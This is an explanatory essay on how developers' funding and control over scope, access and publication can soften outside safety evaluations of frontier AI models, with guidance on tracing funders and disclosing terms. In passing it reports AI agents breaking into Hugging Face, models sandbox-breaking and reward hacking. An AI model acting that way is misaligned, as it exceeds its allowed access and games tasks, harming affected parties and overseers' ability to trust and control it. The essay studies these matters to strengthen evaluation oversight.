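Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made numbers up, but an AI evaluator can produce a misleadingly mild report without inventing anything, as drug company sponsorship has shown in medicine. *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists several ways critics think sponsorship affects trials, including badly chosen comparison treatments, selective reporting and restrictions on publication. It can be hard to tell which of these happened in a given trial. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of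 Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of trials comparing statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), only 20 of the 95 industry-funded articles disclosed the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the article.

A developer can influence the findings before testing begins by choosing the question. It might ask whether its model helps a complete beginner to make a weapon, and get an honest "no". The more worrying case may be a chemistry graduate who is stuck on one step, but an evaluator hired to answer the first question has no reason to look into it.

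The choice of comparison can affect findings just as much. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In eight of the reports, the developers retested the rival models under a common setup, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. When scores are copied, a new model may beat a rival because its developers used a better prompt. In safety testing, a developer benefits instead from comparing its model with rivals that already give plenty of dangerous help, because its own model then seems to add little risk.

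A tester can also repeat a noisy test and keep the best result. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of users' preferences, before releasing Llama 4. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. If ten scores follow a bell curve around the same average, the best will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the developer gains about three points without reporting a false score.

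Funding could also affect where an evaluator sets the threshold for concern. If a model completes a dangerous task in three of 20 attempts, one evaluator might write that it "cannot reliably" do the task, and another that it "can sometimes" do it. Both statements are true, but the first is much more favorable to the developer. Choices like this may partly explain why conclusions agree less with results in sponsored drug trials than in other trials.

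Finally, the developer can hire a lenient evaluator. Suppose ten honest evaluators would give slightly different estimates of a model's danger, and the developer knows from their past work who is the mildest. By hiring that one, it gets a report about 1.5 standard deviations more reassuring than the average, by the same arithmetic as keeping the best of ten scores. Random assignment can prevent this, but a firewall inside the evaluator's office can't, because the bias arises when the developer chooses whom to hire. The Gujarat results suggest that choosing lenient auditors is only part of the problem, because the same audit firms reported differently under the two systems.

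Duflo and colleagues also cite Bazerman and colleagues, who suggest that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, sincere evaluators can be biased without knowing it, and promising to be objective will not help much. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because auditors there reported more truthfully when the terms of their work changed.

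### Direct evidence from AI evaluations

Nobody appears to have published the obvious study, which would give paid and unpaid evaluators the same version of the same model and compare their reports. The closest evidence compares developers' own scores with outsiders' scores, so it tests self-reporting rather than the effect of paying an outside evaluator.

In the most systematic comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took one model from each of eight developers and compared the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest excess was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

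Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, and the reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average across all seven. A difference that small could easily be chance, given a standard error of two to three points for each model. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but it could not detect small ones. Outsiders can also easily run this test, so a developer that cheated would risk getting caught. The test measures an ability that companies like to advertise, unlike the dangerous abilities that safety tests measure.

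Larger differences appeared on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's mathematics questions and owns them. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI claimed 25% for its o3 model, while Epoch AI's independent test found about 10%. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a similar finding about the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI 11%.

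These cases are poor evidence that sponsorship makes an outsider's findings more favourable, though they look bad for OpenAI. Epoch AI built the benchmark with OpenAI's money but published scores less than half as high as OpenAI's. Its agreement let it test any model on the questions and publish the results. OpenAI may also have reported its own scores honestly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested an early version of o3, said the public version used less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use.

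Two testers may score the same model differently simply because they ran the test differently. Testers usually write their own software to run GPQA Diamond, as Epoch AI points out, and they can choose different prompts and settings. They often don't report these choices, which makes it hard to find out why their scores differ. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In matched reports, third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic information needed to repeat a test, and developers supplied none.

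These figures show that readers rarely have two results to compare. They can't establish a bias in favour of developers, because a count of disagreements doesn't show who gave the higher score.

Dave and colleagues studied this question in a simulation where AI models and fixed rules played the parts of developers, funders and other organisations. In one version, the evaluator became a company that charged developers for extra submissions and gave paying developers early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with AI models making the decisions, the difference between developers' scores and their users' satisfaction grew by 0.011 and 0.008 on the simulation's scale. The scores became less informative even though the evaluator sold only advantages and never softened a score. Dave and colleagues claim only the direction of the effect, and even that is weak evidence about real companies,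 whose behaviour the simulation did not measure. They also outline a simulation of developers sponsoring benchmarks, with FrontierMath as the real example, but have not run it.

Medicine has better evidence because, as *Epistemic Corruption* notes, most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so researchers can sort the trials into two groups by funding source. This is harder in fields where disclosure is patchy. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found identifiable industry ties in 20% of papers, but it relied on authors to disclose them, so the true figure may be higher.

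There are also too few AI evaluations for a reliable comparison of paid and unpaid ones. Suppose half of unpaid evaluations were favourable and payment multiplied that share by Cochrane's ratio of 1.27. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only eight of the 40 model reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation. An experiment that gave several evaluators the same model would need fewer evaluations, because it would remove the differences between models.

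### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

Concern for reputation is the main check on bias, and it is stronger for some evaluators than for others. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their auditors and wanted lenient reports. METR relies mainly on donors who want accurate ones. If METR slanted a report and someone found out, it could lose far more than a single contract, and it has no developer's fee to protect. Applying the 80% figure from Gujarat to such an organisation would be a mistake.

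Donor-funded evaluators still need developers to give them access to their models, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The prospect of losing access could influence an evaluator as much as the prospect of losing a contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

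The field is small, so a developer that drops a respected evaluator may struggle to find an equally credible replacement. The specialist organisations that Brundage and colleagues identified were all in the United States and the United Kingdom. But there are also very few frontier developers, so an evaluator might get half its work from one company, whereas a Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year. Losing one client rarely did those teams serious harm, yet false reporting was still common.

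New laws could make an evaluator's reputation matter less to developers. Several American proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them. At present, a developer that volunteers for an outside test gains little from an evaluator nobody trusts. Once the law requires a certificate, any licensed evaluator can provide it, and a lenient one becomes more attractive. Gujarat's old system likewise required a report and let the plant choose its auditor. Assigning evaluators centrally would take that choice away from the company being tested.

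Softened findings are also harder to detect in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney within days and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but a later tester who gets a different result for an AI model could be testing a different version, as with o3. The chance of detecting a softened score on a public benchmark may well be above the 22.5% at which softening stops being profitable, but the chance of detecting softened wording in a judgement about risk is probably far below that.

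In the Gujarat experiment, the old fee of 24,000 rupees was well below the cost of a proper audit for most plants, so auditors often skipped measurements. An AI developer that pays too little for an evaluation, or allows too few days for it, can likewise get a mild report from an honest evaluator, because less thorough testing usually makes a model look safer.

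## Tracing who paid for an evaluation and disclosing it

Readers can only account for a funder's influence if they know who the funder is. System cards often leave this out, so an outsider has to piece it together from the card, the papers behind the tests, the evaluators' websites and charity records. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically give outsiders non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some searches will therefore fail to identify the funder, and it is better to record that than to guess.

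### How to trace the money

Tracing who paid for an evaluation starts with listing every evaluation in the system card, including the ones the developer ran itself. The summary at the front is not enough, because it may not name outside testers. In the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the paragraph on AI research ability cites "external testing" without naming the tester. Three weeks earlier, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had named METR at the same point.

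Each evaluation should have separate entries for who built it and who ran it. If a university wrote a benchmark but the developer ran it, the university's independence is little assurance that the score is unbiased, because the developer chose the settings.

The next step is to find out who funded each builder and each outside tester. The paper that introduced a benchmark usually lists its funders in the acknowledgements. Authors sometimes add a funder later, so it helps to check the earlier versions as well as the latest.

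Some evaluators also publish a list of their funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates and amounts for most donations of $70,000 or more. It also names paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but doesn't give amounts for them and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. One entry is a "small pilot for new benchmark" for Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic began offering to pay for pilots of new tests that year, but Epoch AI does not connect the two, so any link would need to be confirmed.

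Large charitable funders keep searchable databases of their grants. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so it is worth searching under both names.

Tax filings provide some of the missing information. American charities file a yearly return, Form 990. The public copy gives total income and spending but normally leaves out donors' names. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so the funder's return may be more useful than the evaluator's. Neither return will identify someone who gives through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes the grant in its own name. Epoch AI's page names three such donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $600,000.

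Filings come out late, and a single year's figures can mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article by itbb, says that the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research reported income of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would cover more than twelve years of spending at the 2024 rate. Someone who saw only the 2024 income would think Redwood had almost no funders.

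Whoever compiles an entry should send it to the evaluator for corrections before publishing it. They should also ask about support that public records rarely show, such as API credits, free access and consulting work by individual staff. The entry should say "none declared" if the evaluator answers that it received nothing, and "unknown" if it doesn't answer.

### One system card, worked through

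Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. The summary of their card names four hacking tests, and reports that METR's tests of AI research ability agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk was low. The first pass of a search looks like this:

| Evaluation | Who built it | Who ran it | Money and ties found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Summary names no builder; look for the papers | Anthropic | Unknown until the builders are known |
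| OSS-Fuzz | Google runs the software-testing project of that name; summary does not name who made it into an AI test | Anthropic | Google competes with Anthropic and has invested billions of dollars in it |
| Firefox 147 | Mozilla makes the browser; summary does not name who wrote the test | Anthropic | Mozilla works with Anthropic on Firefox's security |
| AI research ability | METR | METR | Donations and free tokens; no developer's money |

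The Mozilla entry comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which quotes a Mozilla engineer on working closely with Anthropic "all year". This is a real tie, but it doesn't make the Firefox test look lenient, because Mozilla wants the browser's bugs found no matter who finds them.

Anthropic ran the four hacking tests on its own model, and that matters more than who paid for them, because the scores would be the company's own even if a charity had paid for every question. METR is the only outside tester in the table. Tracing its funding takes an extra step because some of the money comes through intermediaries. In 2024, for example, METR announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which collects money from many donors.

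The table would be different for other cards. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking tests, as well as outside tests by the publicly funded UK AI Security Institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Help Net Security names METR, Frontier Design and the institute as outside testers.

It is also worth recording which version of a model each outside evaluator tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR had an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. An entry reading "METR, donor-funded" would be accurate but would omit that the tested model differed slightly from the released one.

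### The funders behind 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and funders. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

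Outside evaluators get their money mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Suppose, for example, that ten funders make 30 grants, and each grant is equally likely to come from any of them. The most active funder would typically make about six. If it made 15 instead, chance would be a very poor explanation.

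A foundation with billions of dollars naturally makes more grants than a small one, though, so grants in almost any charitable field would be more concentrated than chance predicts. The result is good evidence that a few funders' decisions matter a great deal to outside evaluators, but not that those funders influence the findings.

Epoch AI's list shows that it depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which has given it about $47.8 million since 2022. That is roughly 96% of the listed donations with a stated amount. Losing this donor would hurt Epoch AI more than losing every paying client on the list.

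The map includes only ties that evaluators and funders have disclosed, so the true share with developer money could be higher. It also starts from system cards, and developers decide which outside tests to mention there. An outsider who tests a public model and criticises it may never appear in the card. Plenty of outside work happens beyond what the cards mention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of how people test for problems such as bias and privacy risks, examined 186 reports by developers and 248 evaluations by outside researchers.

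### Donors, families and jobs

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on people who have invested in a developer. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round names Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and lists Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn has donated his own money to Epoch AI. Its other donors include Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. The three investors may since have sold or given away their Anthropic shares. Funding records do not show whether any of this affects what Epoch AI publishes.

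Epoch AI also has a more direct interest, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It discloses this and argues that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organisation that studies AI, but it means Epoch AI gains a little when AI companies do well.

TNW expects a similar problem across the whole field. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with two METR researchers. TNW points out that Redwood depends on donations, and that much of the next round of philanthropic funding will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370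 billion in charitable assets. If those companies' share prices fell, evaluators' budgets could shrink.

This is mostly a worry about the future, since Coefficient Giving's money has so far come overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended philanthropy's role by arguing that government moves more slowly and that the companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

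Family ties are harder to find, but funders sometimes disclose them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, its public record of the grant disclosed that the two were engaged and that her brother Dario, then at OpenAI, was one of the funder's technical advisers. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which METR later separated from. METR is therefore indirectly connected to Anthropic, but none of these connections gives Anthropic a say in METR's reports.

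People also move between these organisations. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. The paper by Brundage and colleagues calling for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships itself has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if auditing expands. It lists their affiliations on the first page, so readers can take this into account.

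A commercial evaluator's customers can matter as much as a charity's donors. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker that compares the safety of frontier models. The company also does private evaluations for AI labs, but it funds the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control over them. Still, a company's own money comes partly from its customers, and Gray Swan's include labs of the kind it ranks. On its test of reward hacking, in which a model games a task instead of doing it, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates. There is no sign of favouritism, and outsiders can examine the published results. A fuller disclosure would identify which ranked companies are clients and how much of Gray Swan's revenue they provide. It would also state whether Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, paid for any of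 the work.

Findings about an evaluator's funding ties are easy to misuse. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls such connections "readily available and very effective political ammunition" and expects sceptics of AI safety to use them against evaluators. A fair record of a tie includes its date, its size and the evaluator's reply, and doesn't treat the tie as proof of bias.

### FrontierMath

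FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark, not a safety test, but it is a clear case of an evaluator disclosing a funder too late. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The first version of the paper didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch AI updated the paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark.

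The arrangement drew wide attention only in January 2025, when a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known who was paying. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quoted Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, who said six mathematicians with significant roles in the benchmark had told her they did not know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

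Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time o3 launched, and he wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the lab. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had only verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

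Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI later clarified that it was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Holding back 50 solutions would expose serious cheating but not a small advantage. Suppose a model scored 25% on 250 problems whose solutions its developer had, and 10% on the 50 held-out problems. The 15-point difference would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to luck. If the model instead scored 20% on the held-out problems, the five-point difference would be smaller than its standard error and indistinguishable from chance.

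The secrecy did harm even though nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Mathematicians agreed to do the work without knowing whom it would benefit, and most people who saw o3's score didn't know that OpenAI had the answers. Epoch AI could have avoided this by refusing to sign a contract that hid the funder. It now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its website lists OpenAI as the client for developing FrontierMath and for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, but omits what OpenAI paid.

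### A model disclosure statement

Some evaluators now disclose their terms before they start. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the terms of a six-week project inside OpenAI. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to a redaction right, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. The announcement does not state the value of the computing, which may be OpenAI's largest contribution.

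Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another project at OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures among the protocols for these projects.

Standard formats would make such disclosures easier to compare. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a format for reporting the context of an evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, Transluce plans to use AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard whose minimum conditions cover model access, contingent compensation and recusal.

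A short statement can cover all five points of control, along with indirect ties. The evaluator, developer and figures in this one are invented:

> Example Evaluations tested Company D's Model M from 2 to 27 March. Company D paid $180,000 and supplied API credits worth $60,000, together 14% of Example's income for the year. No payment or credit depended on the findings. The two have no agreement on future work, but Example hopes to bid for some. Company D approached Example directly and did not disclose whether it had considered other evaluators. It approved all four staff Example proposed. Company D asked whether the model could help a beginner carry out a cyberattack. Example asked to test skilled users as well, and Company D declined. Example had 18 working days with a near-final version of the model without its usual safeguards. It asked for the model's raw reasoning but did not receive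 it. Example wrote the conclusions. Company D saw the report ten days before publication and removed two passages of attack instructions. The removals did not affect the conclusions. One of Example's main donors owns shares in Company D. The lead tester worked at Company D until 2024 and holds no shares. Another employee has applied for a job there and took no part in this evaluation.

A payment's share of the evaluator's income matters more than its size. A payment of $240,000 is trivial to an organisation with an income of $50 million a year, but could keep a small one open. The refused requests also matter because, in this example, they tell the reader that nobody tested the model with skilled attackers, although the evaluator had wanted to.

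The developer should print the disclosure statement in the system card beside the result, because few readers will look for it on the evaluator's website. Most of the content is easy to provide, since the evaluator already knows what it received and what it asked for, and the developer can check the facts before publication.

### When disclosure backfires

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment on the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Student volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some guessers about this second arrangement but not others.

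| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| From a high guess, without disclosure | About $20 | About $17 |
| From a high guess, with disclosure | About $24 | About $18 |

The warning about the conflict made people more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they weren't warned. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the guesses were still higher and less accurate than without the warning.

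*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined why advisers exaggerated after disclosing a conflict of interest. The advisers did so partly because they expected people to discount what they said. Disclosure also seemed to make them feel morally free to exaggerate, since they had warned the other person.

An AI evaluator might likewise feel freer to choose the milder of two defensible wordings once the report states who paid. Readers wouldn't know how much to correct for this. Even in medicine, the average effect of sponsorship reveals little about any particular trial, and there is no comparable average for AI evaluations.

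The experiments may overstate the danger for professional evaluators. The students advised strangers about jars of coins and had no reputation to protect, whereas an evaluator publishes under its own name and other experts may check its methods. Disclosure can also change behaviour before advisers give any advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they had to disclose it. An evaluator could likewise turn down a developer's fee, but only if it had enough income from other sources.

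In their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. For an AI model, this would mean printing the developer-funded result beside one from a tester the developer didn't pay, on the same version of the model. Readers can seldom make this comparison now, because usually only one party reports a score.

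## Checking who controlled scope, access and publication

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but it still needs developers' permission for most of its work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the developer sets the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only agrees to one.

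There is direct evidence that this dependence affects what evaluators write. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they acknowledged worrying that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Both organisations stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. Their wish to see other investigations follow was respectable, but OpenAI still gained some influence over the wording without paying METR anything, and readers know this only because the evaluators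 disclosed it.

A developer's influence over an evaluation depends on who chose which risks to test, which version of the model the evaluator could use and for how long, which requests the developer refused, and who could cut parts of the report or block its publication. These terms have varied a lot, even among METR's evaluations.

| METR's work | Scope | Model and time | Limits on access | Control over publication |
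|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before release | Informal pilot | Several early versions, not the final one | No fine-tuning | Confidentiality agreement; no right to disclose findings |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | METR's own questions to four companies | Internal models, with their reasoning visible | Companies chose what non-public evidence to share | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence, but not the report |
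| Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | One incident | Six days over three visits | No queries to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public |

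### Who chose the risks

The developer often sets the question that outside reviewers answer. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from Anthropic's written argument that some risk is low, and METR judges whether the argument holds. METR can still disagree. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. But a reviewer who works through a developer's argument may never consider a risk that the developer left out.

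METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report, which focused on the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside AI companies. It designed a detailed questionnaire that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). To avoid an awkward subject, a company would have had to leave a question blank or answer it vaguely, and METR could have compared its response with those of the other three companies.

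One sign that the developer had too much say is a conclusion broader than the test supports, such as a low overall rating for cyber risk after a test that covered only beginners. Another is a list of topics with no explanation of why the evaluator chose them or left others out, since an evaluator that picked its own scope can normally explain it in a sentence or two.

A developer can also influence what outside reviews show overall by choosing when to invite them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. Readers can't detect this from a single report, so they need to compare a company's releases and incidents with the reviews it has allowed. Several reviews of uneventful releases and none after a serious incident would be suspicious. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving METR and Redwood access when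 they were likely to find something embarrassing.

### Which version, and for how long

METR has written that it should not be seen as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect release decisions.

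It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave the team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and didn't let the team fine-tune (further train) the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the released version had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses, such as the ability to process more text at once. It added that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves. These limits were public, but a reader who saw only that an outside group had tested GPT-4 would have been misled.

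A report that gives the model's brand name but no version or date should therefore raise doubts. Differences between the tested and released versions don't always favor the developer, as METR's stronger early copy of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed. It is more worrying when a report finds a model incapable of a task after testing it with its safeguards on. The model may have been able to do the task but refused, and the developer chose which version to supply.

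Evaluators need enough time because rare problems are easy to miss in a small sample. If an AI agent misbehaves in one session out of every 100, an evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen sessions has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reading 300 sessions cuts that to about 5%. "We found no problems" therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how much material it examined.

METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because they found gaps in the data. Reuters reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their last visit. If they had kept to the plan, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set. Charnock and colleagues think a fixed deadline may also discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding, since doing so could stop them from finishing the planned work.

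An honest report on a rushed evaluation will usually mention tests the evaluator had to drop. If the developer controlled the report as well as the schedule, the report may give no dates and describe only the tests the evaluator completed.

### What the developer refused

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved, so they couldn't check their explanation of its behaviour by putting it in a similar situation. They could read what the agents had written, but they could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Readers can allow for these limits because the two organisations reported them.

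It is harder for readers to allow for an evaluation's limits when the evaluator lists everything it received but not what it requested and didn't get. If the developer granted every request, the evaluator can say so in one sentence, and without that sentence readers can't tell whether it did. Phrases such as "the company informed us" are also worth noticing, particularly near an important conclusion, because they may mean that the evaluator had to accept a statement it couldn't check.

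Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to them. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

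The interviews need to be private because employees may not criticise their company in front of colleagues, and an engineer who knows that a safety test was badly run is unlikely to say so in front of a manager. A measure under discussion in the autumn of 2026 could remove that privacy by having developers' staff watch embedded evaluators at work to prevent leaks. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff might move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. An evaluator should therefore disclose whether anyone from the company attended its interviews.

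### Who could cut or block the text

A developer may have the right to correct errors, remove certain information, approve the whole text or stop its publication. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a frontier developer is confidential, so a confidentiality clause like this can work as a veto on publication even if the contract doesn't call it one.

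OpenAI's redaction right in the Hugging Face investigation was almost as broad, and let it remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. OpenAI evidently used the right with some restraint, because the published report describes methods, evidence and limits on access, and explains how much the redactions matter. But when the evaluators started, they had no guarantee that it would.

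METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept editorial control and didn't need anyone's approval to publish. OpenAI accepted these terms but reviewed and approved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, so a fixed company policy can't explain the difference. However, Charnock and colleagues note that METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which conclusions originally had more evidence.

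Undue control over a report's text often leaves inconsistencies. The recommendations may address a problem that the findings barely mention, or the summary may be more confident than the full report. Redactions may appear mainly beside unfavorable findings. A conclusion with no evidence is also a reason for doubt, though sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

Softened wording is harder to spot than a redaction because it leaves no blacked-out text. Publishing more than one version of a review lets readers compare the wording. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's report on automated research, with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions, so readers can check whether the criticism became milder while METR and Anthropic were talking.

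An evaluator that has seen the full text can also judge the developer's redactions. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic removed from the public version. In an earlier review, METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. These reviews give the public assurance it would otherwise lack, provided it trusts METR.

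### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of publication. In all of them, the developer's relevant staff would receive the full findings in private.

| What the public gets | Why a developer might prefer it | What readers cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least risk of leaks or embarrassment | Whether a review even took place |
| A statement naming the developer, purpose and dates | Some credit for allowing a review, with no findings to defend | What the evaluator found |
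| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Less sensitive material to check and remove | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
| A detailed report with methods, evidence and reasoning | More credibility if the findings are good | Whatever the developer has redacted |

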